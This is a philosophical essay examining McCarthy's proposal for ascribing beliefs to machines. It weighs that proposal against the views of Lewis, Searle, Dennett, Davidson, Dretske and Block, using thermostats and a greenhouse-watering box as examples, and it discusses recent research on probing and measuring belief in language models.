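McCarthy thought ascribing mental qualities was most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats and operating systems, but most useful for things whose structure people know very little about. Trained neural networks fit both descriptions. Anyone who downloads an open model has all its weights and can record every number it calculates. But nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer just by reading billions of numbers, and researchers have traced only some of the mechanisms inside these models, such as those Yang and colleagues found for word puzzles.

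Some of McCarthy's six reasons are therefore weaker for these networks than for a time-sharing system. Researchers can observe an open model's state completely, and they can run a copy of the model instead of a slow simulation, though they still can't simulate all the people who will use it. Other reasons are much stronger. A time-sharing system's listing was long, but programmers had written it in a language others could read. A network's weights are far harder to understand, so a short description of what the network believes would be much more useful for predicting its behaviour in general and for comparing it with another network.

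The argument from the designer's intentions mostly fails for networks, because nobody writes a network's beliefs into it one by one. The time-sharing system's designer had written the routines that produced its beliefs, so a repairer could expect them to resemble what the designer had in mind. People who ascribe beliefs to a network have to test those ascriptions against its behaviour and whatever mechanisms they can find, and a mistake is harder to catch than when the repairer could look up the quota routine.

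In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes thought it might be possible to create artificial intelligence without understanding it, by letting programs mutate in a simulation of natural selection. They called this dangerous, because a program that was intelligent in a way its designer didn't understand "might get out of control", and they preferred to work out what intelligence is first. Training a neural network can also produce a capable program that its developers don't understand in detail, though the process isn't the same as natural selection.

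## Can belief be defined for any machine?

McCarthy said that a time-sharing system believes a user's quota is used up, but he still had to explain what makes such an ascription correct. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he looked for an explanation that would cover operating systems, dogs and people. His definition gives criteria for judging a proposal about which beliefs a machine has, rather than saying what a belief is.

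### Why not define belief by behaviour?

Under a behavioural definition, a system believes something if it behaves, or tends to behave, in a certain way. Many philosophers liked such definitions because they require no assumptions about hidden inner states. McCarthy objected mainly that one mental state can stop another from showing in behaviour. For example, a person may think a colleague is thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

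George Bealer states the difficulty more exactly in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism* (1978). Going without food may make someone want food if they believe food will relieve hunger, but not if they believe it will cause painful cramps. A definition of the desire therefore has to mention beliefs, and vice versa.

McCarthy also argued from computing, imagining a determined behaviourist who tries to understand an electronic computer by defining its qualities one at a time in terms of its behaviour. The behaviourist would make no progress without guessing that the machine has a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure, and then testing the whole guess at once. Programmers build beliefs into a program to get a certain behaviour, but they could have got the same behaviour in other ways, and the program doesn't always behave as intended.

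These are good arguments against defining mental states one by one, but they are weaker against defining a whole set of states together by their links to behaviour and to each other. McCarthy's own proposal partly takes this second approach.

### From one machine to every machine

An engineer who knows how a machine is built can write a *belief predicate*, B(s,p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. The sentences can be in any language the engineer finds convenient, such as English for a dog's beliefs, and he doesn't have to suppose that the machine contains any sentences. McCarthy called this a *first-order structural definition*. It is structural because it refers to the machine's state, and first-order because it makes general claims only about things like states and sentences, not about predicates.

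Such a predicate applies to only one machine. A general formula, B(W,M,s,p), would give the beliefs of any machine M in any world W. McCarthy wrote that he didn't see how to give such a formula and thought it impossible. He offered no proof, but the formula would have to cover every possible way of building a machine that has beliefs. An electric charge, a hole in a punched card and a pattern of nerve signals might each amount to the belief that it is raining, and the same charge in another machine might not amount to any belief.

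McCarthy therefore turned to a *second-order structural definition*, β(W,M,B), which holds when B is a good belief predicate for machine M in world W. A good predicate ascribes the beliefs people would expect M to have, whether or not those beliefs are true. He listed seven criteria for such a predicate.

Imagine a box that waters a greenhouse. Every hour it reads a soil probe. If the soil is dry, it stores the mark D, opens a valve for a minute and displays "SOIL DRY". If the soil is wet, it stores W, keeps the valve shut and displays "SOIL WET". If someone has unplugged the probe, it stores X and displays "CHECK PROBE".

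A *plain* predicate ascribes "The soil is dry" to the box in state D and "The soil is wet" in state W. In every state it also ascribes "Opening the valve wets the soil" and the goal "It would be good if the soil were wet". An *upside-down* predicate swaps "wet" and "dry" throughout, so in state D the box believes the soil is wet, wants it dry and thinks opening the valve will dry it.

| McCarthy's criterion | Plain predicate | Upside-down predicate |
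|---|---|---|
| **Obvious consequences:** the beliefs include the obvious consequences of some of the others. | In D, the box also believes that the soil isn't wet. | In D, the box also believes that the soil isn't dry. |
| **Reasonable change:** new beliefs follow from old ones or come from observation or messages, and they don't change too fast. | The box starts to believe the soil is dry when it dries out. | The box starts to believe the soil is wet when it dries out. |
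| **Consistency:** the beliefs contradict each other as little as possible. | No contradictions | No contradictions |
| **Rational action:** the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. | It opens the valve to wet the soil. | It opens the valve to dry the soil. |
| **Sincere communication:** the machine believes what it asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying. | The display matches the belief. | The display contradicts the belief, so the box must be lying. |
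| **Introspection:** some machines have beliefs about their own beliefs or ignorance. | In X, the box believes it doesn't know whether the soil is dry. | The same |
| **Economy:** fewer and steadier beliefs are better if they explain as much. | Two beliefs that never change, and one that does | The same, plus a reason for lying |

The box's actions are equally rational under both predicates, so their rationality gives no basis for choosing between them. The reversed predicate fails because it would mean that the box's beliefs are false whenever the probe works, and that the box lies about them for no apparent purpose.

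McCarthy made the economy criterion partly precise. If one predicate ascribes all the beliefs that another does and more, but explains no more of the machine's outputs or state changes, the predicate that ascribes fewer beliefs is better. This rules out adding "Tomatoes need water" to the box's beliefs, and it ensures that stones have none. It might also rule out the introspective belief in state X, since "the box has no belief about the soil" explains the behaviour just as well. McCarthy didn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other. He expected further thought to make them somewhat more precise, but he wanted them to stay rather vague because belief covers a family of cases.

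### Counterfactuals inside a theory

If we say that the box opened the valve because it believed the soil was dry, we suggest that it wouldn't have opened it if it had believed something else. McCarthy thought that many mental terms depend on *counterfactuals* like this one, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, an action is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different.

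But the box's intention to keep the soil wet is spread over the circuits that connect the marks to the valve, so no one could change it while leaving everything else alone. In McCarthy's terms, no single state of the world corresponds to the same box with a different intention.

McCarthy's solution was to define such terms relative to an *approximate theory*. A detailed theory T describes the box's circuits by a state s, and a simpler theory T′ describes the box by a state s′. When T′ applies, some s′ corresponds to s, and certain quantities have the same value in both theories. T′ may also contain quantities with no counterpart in T, such as the box's intention. The variables of T′ can change independently, which he called its Cartesian product structure, so "the same box with a different intention" has a definite meaning within T′.

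In his numerical example, a quantity u depends on three others by the rule u = f(x,y,z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. Currently x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. Within the theory, if x were 2, u would be 5, because only x changes. In the wider world, someone could object that if x were 2, y would be 3, and then u might not be 5.

In one of McCarthy's examples, two ski instructors disagree about why a student fell. One says he wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. The other blames his failure to put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that it was the knees. The film shows only what happened, so it can't by itself settle what would have happened if he had bent them. McCarthy argued that the instructors agree because they share a theory of skiing, and that neither imagines a whole alternative world.

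McCarthy judged a counterfactual by what follows from a theory, and he meant this as a criticism of the philosopher David Lewis. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis held, roughly, that "if he had bent his knees, he wouldn't have fallen" is true if the skier stays upright in the possible worlds most like ours in which he bends them. McCarthy thought his own account might be better because a theory gives definite answers and people can test it on other evidence, such as other skiers' falls. A follower of Lewis can reply that ski instructors use their theory of skiing to tell which worlds are most like ours. Lewis's account also applies where nobody has a theory. McCarthy's account has an advantage for AI because a program could calculate the answer. People may still dispute whether to accept the theory, but McCarthy treated that as a separate question from what follows within it.

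Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed mainly in the 1990s, also evaluate counterfactuals within a model. Each variable in these models has its own equation. To find out what would happen if x were 2, a researcher replaces the equation for x with "x = 2", keeps the other equations and recalculates.

Suppose that u = 2x + yz, which fits McCarthy's numbers, and that y = 2x − 1. Setting x to 2 makes y equal to 3 and u equal to 7. McCarthy's answer was 5 because he held the values of y and z fixed. Pearl's method holds the equations fixed instead, so it recalculates y when x changes. Someone who objects that y would change can therefore add an equation for y and keep the general approach.

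### Defining many terms at once

Lewis had also worked on defining mental terms, and here he and McCarthy were closer. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, explain Lewis's method with his own detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb, and that X gave Z a lead pipe. The guests don't know who X, Y and Z are, but the story gives each conspirator a role. If only Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, they are X, Y and Z.

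Lewis (1970, 1972) did the same with theories. Write a theory as one long sentence T(t₁,…,tₙ), where the t's are its new terms. Replace the new terms with variables and say that something fits:

∃x₁…∃xₙ T(x₁,…,xₙ)

This is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*, named after Frank Ramsey. Lewis strengthened it to say that exactly one set of things fits. Each new term then has an explicit definition. For example, t₁ is whatever comes first in the only set that fits. The roles can mention one another without making the definitions circular, so Bealer's point about food and cramps is no obstacle.

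For the mind, T consists of common-sense platitudes that connect beliefs, desires and pains to situations and behaviour. *Analytic functionalism* is the view that these platitudes give mental terms their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from versions of functionalism that also draw on scientific experiments.

β works in a similar way. It defines beliefs and goals together, by their links to inputs, outputs and each other, and leaves open what the machine is made of. McCarthy remarked in a note that Putnam's *On Properties* (1970) also proposed what amount to second-order definitions of psychological properties.

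But Lewis was looking for the inner state that plays the role of a given mental state. On his view, if neurophysiologists discover that the firing of certain nerve fibres plays the role of pain in humans, then that firing *is* pain in humans. McCarthy's predicate instead relates a state of the whole machine to a set of sentences, and no part of the machine has to be the belief.

The two men also treated ties differently. If several sets of things fit a theory equally well, Lewis held that its new terms name nothing. McCarthy kept whatever the good predicates have in common. A machine in state s believes p if every reasonably good predicate says so:

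∀B (β(W,M,B) → B(s,p))

This formula is a general definition of belief that covers any machine in any world. It begins "for every predicate B", so it isn't first-order and doesn't contradict McCarthy's claim that a general first-order definition is impossible. The definition needs a small repair, which is to require that at least one good belief predicate exist. Otherwise, for a machine with no good belief predicate, the formula is true of every sentence, and the machine believes everything.

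McCarthy used the distinction between first-order and second-order definitions to answer three philosophers, including Gilbert Ryle and D. M. Armstrong. He thought Ryle had rejected definitions of mental qualities by a machine's states because Ryle tacitly required them to be first-order and to refer directly to states of the world, without an approximate theory in between. Armstrong had tried to define mental concepts by states of the brain in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). McCarthy agreed with the aim but thought Armstrong relied too much on dispositions and used methods too weak even to define the properties of computer programs.

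The third was Donald Davidson, who in 1973 imagined an artificial man whose physical structure is completely known, and argued that even this man's mental qualities couldn't be defined physically. McCarthy replied that this ruled out only first-order definitions, and conjectured that many arguments against reducing the mind to physics would turn out to be rough versions of the same point. His reply is incomplete, because β's criteria use words like "obvious", "reasonable" and "rational", which he didn't define in physical terms either. Davidson thought that standards of rationality govern any ascription of belief and have no place in physics. McCarthy built such standards into β, so he may not have avoided Davidson's conclusion as fully as he supposed.

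### Would good rivals be rare?

A definition of belief would be of little use if very different predicates satisfied it for the same machine. McCarthy didn't expect this to happen, and compared finding a belief predicate to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker guesses a cipher that would turn some plausible message into the text in front of her. She never proves that her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two solutions unless the text is very short.

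The mathematician Claude Shannon had explained why in 1949. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 2⁸⁸ possible keys. English is so predictable that each extra letter of text eliminates most of the remaining keys, and after about thirty letters usually only one gives a sensible message. But if the key is random and as long as the message, the text could stand for any message of that length, so even a long text doesn't reveal the right one.

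The cipher analogy therefore supports McCarthy only if belief predicates are like short keys. A predicate that gives each state its own arbitrary list of beliefs is like a key as long as the message. The economy criterion is meant to exclude such predicates, so it is much more important than its place at the end of his list suggests.

The greenhouse box is like a very short cryptogram, which can have more than one good solution. If someone removes the box's display, a *probe* predicate, which ascribes beliefs only about whether the probe's signal is low and a goal of keeping the signal high, does about as well as the plain one. Because these two good predicates disagree, McCarthy's rule ascribes neither belief to the box. At most, it ascribes the belief that either the soil is dry or the signal is low, which poorly explains why the box opens the valve. So what two good predicates have in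 common may not itself be a good predicate.

The choice of predicate also matters in practice. If a cat knocks the probe out of the soil, the box has a false belief according to the plain predicate and a true one according to the probe predicate. McCarthy wanted to diagnose faults as false beliefs, so he would need a reason to prefer the plain predicate. The box's purpose is an obvious reason, but it isn't among his criteria.

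In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine had given a general argument for expecting rival interpretations. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and she could make either translation fit everything the speakers are disposed to say by adjusting her translations of other words. The upside-down predicate can be rescued in the same way. If "SOIL DRY" on the display means that the soil is wet, the display matches the belief that the predicate ascribes to the box, and only the criterion of reasonable change clearly counts against the predicate.

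McCarthy argued that if radically different ascriptions were equally good, people would notice ambiguities they couldn't resolve in what they say about their acquaintances. This doesn't answer Quine, because rival ascriptions that agree on all behaviour would never lead to a noticeable disagreement, and people with similar upbringings may have learned to choose the same one.

A better reply is that McCarthy allowed evidence from inside the machine. If a program keeps one record for each rabbit and none for ears or feet, it is simpler to say that it counts rabbits than that it counts rabbit parts. Quine thought that even all the physical facts would not determine a single correct translation. But rival interpretations tend to become more elaborate as they are made to fit more facts, and McCarthy only needed good rivals to be rare.

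Max Newman raised a different problem in a 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell. Suppose a theory specifies only that certain things stand in *some* relation with a certain structure. If there are enough things, someone can always construct such a relation, so we learn little more from the theory than how many things there are. Butterfield and Gomes describe the general worry as truth and reference being too easy to attain. Likewise, if β required only consistency and obvious consequences, a cloud with enough distinguishable states could have beliefs about the French Revolution.

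β requires more than structure, however. Its sentences already have meanings in the observer's language, and the beliefs have to fit the machine's observations, messages and actions. Lewis's answer to a related argument by Putnam was that some properties are more natural than others, so artificially constructed ones don't count. Butterfield and Gomes can't accept a single standard of naturalness for every theory and every possible world. Economy does some of the same work for McCarthy without such a standard, but how economical a set of beliefs looks depends partly on the language used to list them.

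### What if exactly one predicate fits?

Complete success would bring its own difficulty. In the 1950s the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a theorem about first-order theories, which van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, applies to several philosophical debates. Suppose a theory uses some old vocabulary and a new predicate P. Suppose also that any two models of the theory that contain the same objects and agree on the old vocabulary must agree on P. Then the theory implies an explicit definition,

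∀x (Px ↔ φ(x))

where φ is a first-order formula that uses only the old vocabulary.

Suppose McCarthy could write his criteria for belief as a first-order theory, using a vocabulary that describes machines, worlds and sentences. If the criteria allowed exactly one good belief predicate for every machine, then by Beth's definability theorem belief would have a general first-order definition in that vocabulary, which he thought impossible. The theorem also raises a problem for philosophers who say that physical facts fix all the mental facts but that nobody can define mental terms physically.

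McCarthy has two good replies. First, he never claimed perfect uniqueness, and he wanted the criteria to remain vague. Second, the economy criterion compares a predicate with all its rivals, which is naturally a second-order condition. Van Benthem points out that in second-order logic anyone can routinely produce an explicit definition by quantifying over the unwanted vocabulary, and he regards this sort of reduction as harmless. McCarthy's own "for every good B" formula closely resembles such a definition. Even a first-order definition might be too long to use, and people would then still need the word "belief".

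A few years later McCarthy took a more relaxed view of definitions. In *Ascriptionism* (McCarthy, 1983), he described a child who says "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand". The child has no rule for when dogs have beliefs and doesn't need one. McCarthy now thought that looking for a sentence of the form "X believes p if and only if…" led mostly to pedantry. He thought researchers should study the cases nearly everyone agrees on, and how belief relates to wants and intentions in those cases. This advice is sensible for dogs, but less helpful for a new kind of machine when people disagree about whether it has beliefs at all.

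### Criteria for language models

Researchers have again proposed criteria for belief, this time for language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein look for a pattern of activity inside a model that marks sentences as true or false. They count the pattern as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements.

| Requirement | What it means | Nearest thing in McCarthy |
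|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model is mostly right about settled questions that it should be able to answer. | None, though beliefs should come from observation |
| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent, extend to combinations of sentences and survive rewording. | Consistency and obvious consequences |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the beliefs works for cities, numbers and other subjects. | A preference for predicates that fit a whole family of machines |
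| Use | The model relies on the pattern when it produces its answers. | Rational action |

McCarthy didn't require a machine to store its beliefs in any particular form, so he had less need of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time, which was McCarthy's second criterion. They also don't require sincerity, which makes sense because they hope to catch models that lie.

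Herrmann and Levinstein found the uniqueness problem in practice. Other researchers had trained *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected another property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Requiring a probe's answers to be coherent doesn't solve this by itself, because answers that track what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as answers that track what is true.

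Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show that a language model's behaviour can reveal a good deal about its beliefs, though Herrmann and Levinstein had thought it too limited to do so. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments would turn out. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They then tried to represent the model's belief about the case as a single number between 0 and 1, which they estimated from some of its answers and used to predict the rest.

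Without restrictions this would prove nothing, because a single number can in principle encode any behaviour, as with the overlong key. Smolin and Wilder therefore required a simple relationship between belief and behaviour. For instance, the more strongly a model believes that a patient has kidney disease, the more likely it must be to recommend a test. Under this restriction, predictions for the most capable models put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

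This is close to a practical test of β that relies mainly on rational action and economy. It is good evidence that capable models behave as if they have stable degrees of belief about such questions, but weaker evidence of what exactly they believe. "The patient has kidney disease" and "a doctor would say that the patient has kidney disease" might get nearly the same number in every case, just as dry soil and a low signal usually occur together.

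Smolin and Wilder also asked whether beliefs belong to a model or to one run of it. They had two models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. McCarthy's notation already allows for this. B(s,p) ascribes a belief to a machine in a particular state, so the same model can believe that a player is the werewolf after one line of reasoning and doubt it after another.

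## Does a thermostat have beliefs?

McCarthy tried out his definition of belief on the thermostat. He admitted that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them. He used the example because such a simple machine makes it clear what ascribing beliefs involves, and "partly as a provocation" to people who thought talk of machines having beliefs was sloppy.

### Three beliefs and a goal

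McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, and off when it is a degree warmer. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his own thermostat had, and McCarthy gave much the same list. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the story from one of Searle's books.

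The thermostat has no other beliefs. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on, what the weather is like or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold". The parts of the sentence "The room is too cold" belong to the language of the person describing the thermostat.

The thermostat's three beliefs do fairly well by McCarthy's criteria for a good belief predicate. They come from observation, they don't conflict, and they lead to actions that serve the goal. But the thermostat doesn't reason, and it sends commands to the furnace, not assertions. McCarthy concluded that ascribing beliefs was of "modest intellectual benefit" here. It helps most with thermostats as a class, because the same three beliefs fit them all even though they measure temperature in different ways. He didn't think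 complexity was the deciding factor, since he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is more complex than a thermostat.

If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, the thermostat's state no longer affects the heat. McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because this might help a repairer. He justified this by saying that people may describe the object as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. That description, like the plain predicate for the greenhouse box, depends on what the machine is for.

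McCarthy also described a heating fault that made the upstairs of his house too hot. He considered that the upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed it was cold there, or that the furnace thermostat might have wrongly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck, and the system didn't know it had failed. The household turned everything off, let the whole house cool and then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the system was physically capable of doing this itself, but lacked the knowledge or the will. He wanted a system that would know whether its actions had worked. The example makes a stronger case for mental terms than the simple thermostat does, because "it believed wrongly" and "it tried and couldn't" locate the fault in different parts of the system.

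### Searle's objection

People say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle argued that people naturally talk as if tools had purposes and knowledge of their own because tools extend their owners' purposes. He thought such talk was metaphorical and proved nothing about minds.

Searle also objected that McCarthy's view would ruin AI as a science of the mind. Such a science should explain how things with minds differ from things without them, such as thermostats and livers. It can't do that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as a person's husband or wife, and most other machines have them too. Searle held that thermostats in fact have no beliefs and that any theory that denied this was false. He said he was asserting this without argument.

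Searle said that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. A thermostat has no nervous beliefs, but McCarthy had never claimed that it did. Searle also said that beliefs have content and conditions under which they are true. This doesn't clearly exclude the thermostat, because "The room is too cold" is true in some conditions and false in others. To exclude it, Searle needed a reason to think that this content belonged only to our description of the thermostat.

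Searle distinguished two kinds of ascription when he replied to his critics in the same journal issue. "Carter believes he can win the election" states a fact about Jimmy Carter's mind, and Searle called the intentionality of such states *intrinsic*. "*Es regnet*" means that it's raining only because German speakers use it that way. The sentence has no mental states, so people who describe its meaning are indirectly describing themselves. Searle thought the same was true when people ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, and he accused McCarthy of confusing the two kinds.

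Searle later distinguished the German sentence from the thermostat. The sentence really has a meaning, though that meaning derives from people. The thermostat has only *as-if* intentionality, meaning it behaves as if it had beliefs, much as a dry lawn looks thirsty. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, also distinguishes intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show which machines have only as-if beliefs. Searle's test was biological. He said that to show thermostats had beliefs as people do, someone would have to discover that they had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states, or something similar. A functionalist would reject that test, and Searle's main argument for it was the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle's explanation of the metaphor is also incomplete,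 because it relies on machines being our tools, and people describe other things the same way. An electrician once told Daniel Dennett, for example, that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

### Candles, zero and one

McCarthy thought Searle had misunderstood him. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he denied that all machinery has beliefs and said he hadn't meant telephones, light switches or calculators. He thought it was useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when this was the best way to express what somebody knew about it and the beliefs satisfied axioms like his. Thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. McCarthy said that this explanation makes proper use of the child's concepts.

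John McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with treating 0 and 1 as numbers. We wouldn't need a number system if we only dealt with empty baskets and single apples, but mathematicians still include 0 and 1 in it. He argued that a theory of belief should likewise cover simple cases as well as interesting ones.

McCarthy's reply answers the charge that minds would be everywhere. A theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats but not to telephones still distinguishes things that have beliefs from things that don't, even if Searle would classify them differently. McCarthy's reply is weaker against the charge that the ascription is metaphorical. By tying belief to the best way of expressing *someone's* knowledge, he came close to conceding that the ascription depends on the observer. The child could also make the prediction without ascribing a belief. "The candle will warm the thermostat,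 and then it will turn off the furnace" is just as short and leads to the same prediction.

The comparison with numbers has a similar weakness. Mathematicians accept 0 as a number because it obeys the same laws of arithmetic as other numbers. The laws of belief barely apply to a thermostat, since its beliefs never combine to produce a new one. McCarthy showed that a theory can reasonably include trivial cases, but not that the thermostat is a trivial case of belief.

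Searle objected so vigorously that McCarthy (1987), in *Themes from John Searle*, later ascribed only "weak" mental qualities to machines. These are internal properties that correlate with behaviour in some of the ways that a person's beliefs do. He still maintained that excluding thermostats would require arbitrary and ugly rules, which fairly challenged his critics to find a rule that wasn't arbitrary. But he admitted that the difference between weak and genuine mental qualities wasn't clear to him.

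### The intentional stance

Dennett had already given a general account of when such ascriptions make sense. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three "stances", or ways to predict what a chess computer will do. They also apply to a thermostat.

| Stance | What the prediction relies on | Chess computer | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The object's physical state and the laws of nature | It won't reply, because it isn't plugged in. | It won't work, because the contacts have rusted. |
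| Design | How it is meant to work, assuming that nothing breaks | Its program tells it to move the bishop here. | The setting is 20 degrees, so it will turn on the heat at 19. |
| Intentional | What it would be rational to do, given its information and goals | It won't take the knight, because it knows it would then lose its rook. | It thinks the room is too cold, so it will turn on the heat. |

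The best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to take the intentional stance, working out the most rational move and expecting the machine to make it. For a thermostat, the design stance works just as well, so the intentional stance has no advantage.

In 1971 Dennett didn't claim that the chess computer really had beliefs. Someone who preferred to talk of its "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" would make exactly the same predictions. (Newell later compared Dennett's intentional stance with his own knowledge level.) Dennett (1981) went much further in *True Believers*, arguing that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour.

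Daniel Dennett had to make sure that his test for having beliefs didn't include everything. Someone might say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would, so ascribing the belief and desire to it adds no predictive power.

Dennett also wanted to avoid concluding that the same thing could be a believer for a child but not for an engineer. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. If they saw only particles, they would miss that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless different finger movements or words, with the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. McCarthy's reply to Searle needed an argument like this but did not include one.

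### A thermostat with eyes and ears

Dennett thought the thermostat was about the weakest example of belief that anyone could take seriously. He played along and ascribed about half a dozen beliefs to it, including some about whether the boiler was on, although McCarthy had ascribed none about the boiler. He then pointed out that this was too generous, because the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Nothing in the unit is specific to heat, so at most it can believe that some A is too F, without any indication of what A and F are.

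Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. She adds enough geographical knowledge that, if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Its "too cold" state can now have many causes and many uses, including as a premise in further reasoning.

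Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. The original unit could control a water tank, but one that looks for shivering people and orders fuel could not. Dennett was willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room once nobody could think of another place where it would work. He saw "no magic moment" at which a thermostat begins to represent the world. Thermostats and people differ in degree, but so greatly that we learn very little about how a person works by understanding a thermostat.

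This answers Searle better than McCarthy does. It explains what a thermostat lacks, and a science of the mind could study the difference even if there is no sharp boundary. But as Dennett says, the simple thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because someone fastened it to that boiler. A critic could say that the enriched device also gets its content from its engineer, who simply did more work.

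Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who agreed with much of Dennett's view, wanted a stricter test. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets out his "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unites cases that nothing else does. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every closing of the switch, so beliefs and desires aren't needed. McCarthy could reply that no single mechanism explains all thermostats. That would justify using the word "belief" to compare thermostats, without giving him a reason to think that any particular thermostat has beliefs.

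### Does a believer need language?

Donald Davidson set a much harder condition: only a creature with language can have beliefs. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and later papers, he argued first that a believer needs the concept of belief, because believing something involves understanding that it might be false. A woman who is surprised to find no coin in her pocket, for example, notices a difference between what she believed and what is true. Second, he argued that creatures acquire the idea of this difference only by interpreting one another's speech.

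A thermostat fails at the first step of Davidson's argument because it can't be surprised. The candle can make it wrong, but when someone takes the candle away, the thermostat just changes state. Davidson also thought that beliefs come only in large networks, so three beliefs would be far too few.

Davidson's condition, that a believer must have the concept of belief, rules out a complex program less clearly than it rules out a thermostat. McCarthy's imaginary trip planner, which had to allow for a travel agent's mistakes, had at least the beginnings of that concept. Language models can explain what a false belief is and correct their own mistakes. Davidson might still have doubted that they have beliefs, because he thought that words get a definite content when speakers respond both to each other and to the same objects. But his theory doesn't rule out machines as such, and in *Rational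 Animals* he declined to decide whether their origin is all that keeps computers from being rational.

But his condition also excludes dogs and babies. Searle, who was sure that thermostats have no beliefs, was happy to ascribe mental states to dogs. *Davidson on Believers* concludes that the argument works only by shifting between different meanings of "concept of belief". If having the concept means being able to predict what someone with a false belief will do, most three-year-olds would have no beliefs, because they fail the standard tests of this ability. If it means something less demanding, animals without language may have it too.

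### Does the state have a job of its own?

Fred Dretske's condition concerns how a state came to control behaviour. Tree rings indicate a tree's age without having that job, whereas a fuel gauge has the job of indicating how much petrol is left because people gave it that job. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a belief is an internal state that has acquired such a job through the creature's own learning. For example, a jay that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly then avoids anything that looks like one. Some state in the jay's brain already indicated the butterfly's appearance, and learning connected that state to avoidance *because* of what it indicated.

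The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and its bending operates the switch. But it operates the switch because a manufacturer noticed what it indicates and put it there. The strip has a function only in the sense that the fuel gauge does. Dretske thus agreed with Searle that the thermostat has no beliefs, but he didn't require a believer to have neurons, and his rule isn't arbitrary.

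The rule depends on how a state got its job, not on how complex the system is. A programmer gave the time-sharing system's record of a user's quota its job, however many thousands of lines of code surrounded it. A neural network's internal states are different, because training strengthens connections that improve its answers. If a state comes to control the output because it indicates something useful, it may have acquired its job in roughly Dretske's way. People choose what a network trains on, but that need not rule this out, since they also choose what to teach a dog. Even a thermostat that learned when its owners get up might have a better claim to one small belief than a huge program written entirely by hand.

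### Does it matter how the behaviour comes about?

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of sensible behaviour guarantees intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the judge's first remark and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could converse as well as a person for an hour, but Block said that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that the programmers had done all the thinking.

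Block's example was about intelligence, but it is just as much a problem for Dennett's account of belief. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict the machine's replies very well, even though the only connection between its replies about rain and its replies about umbrellas is that the programmers wrote both.

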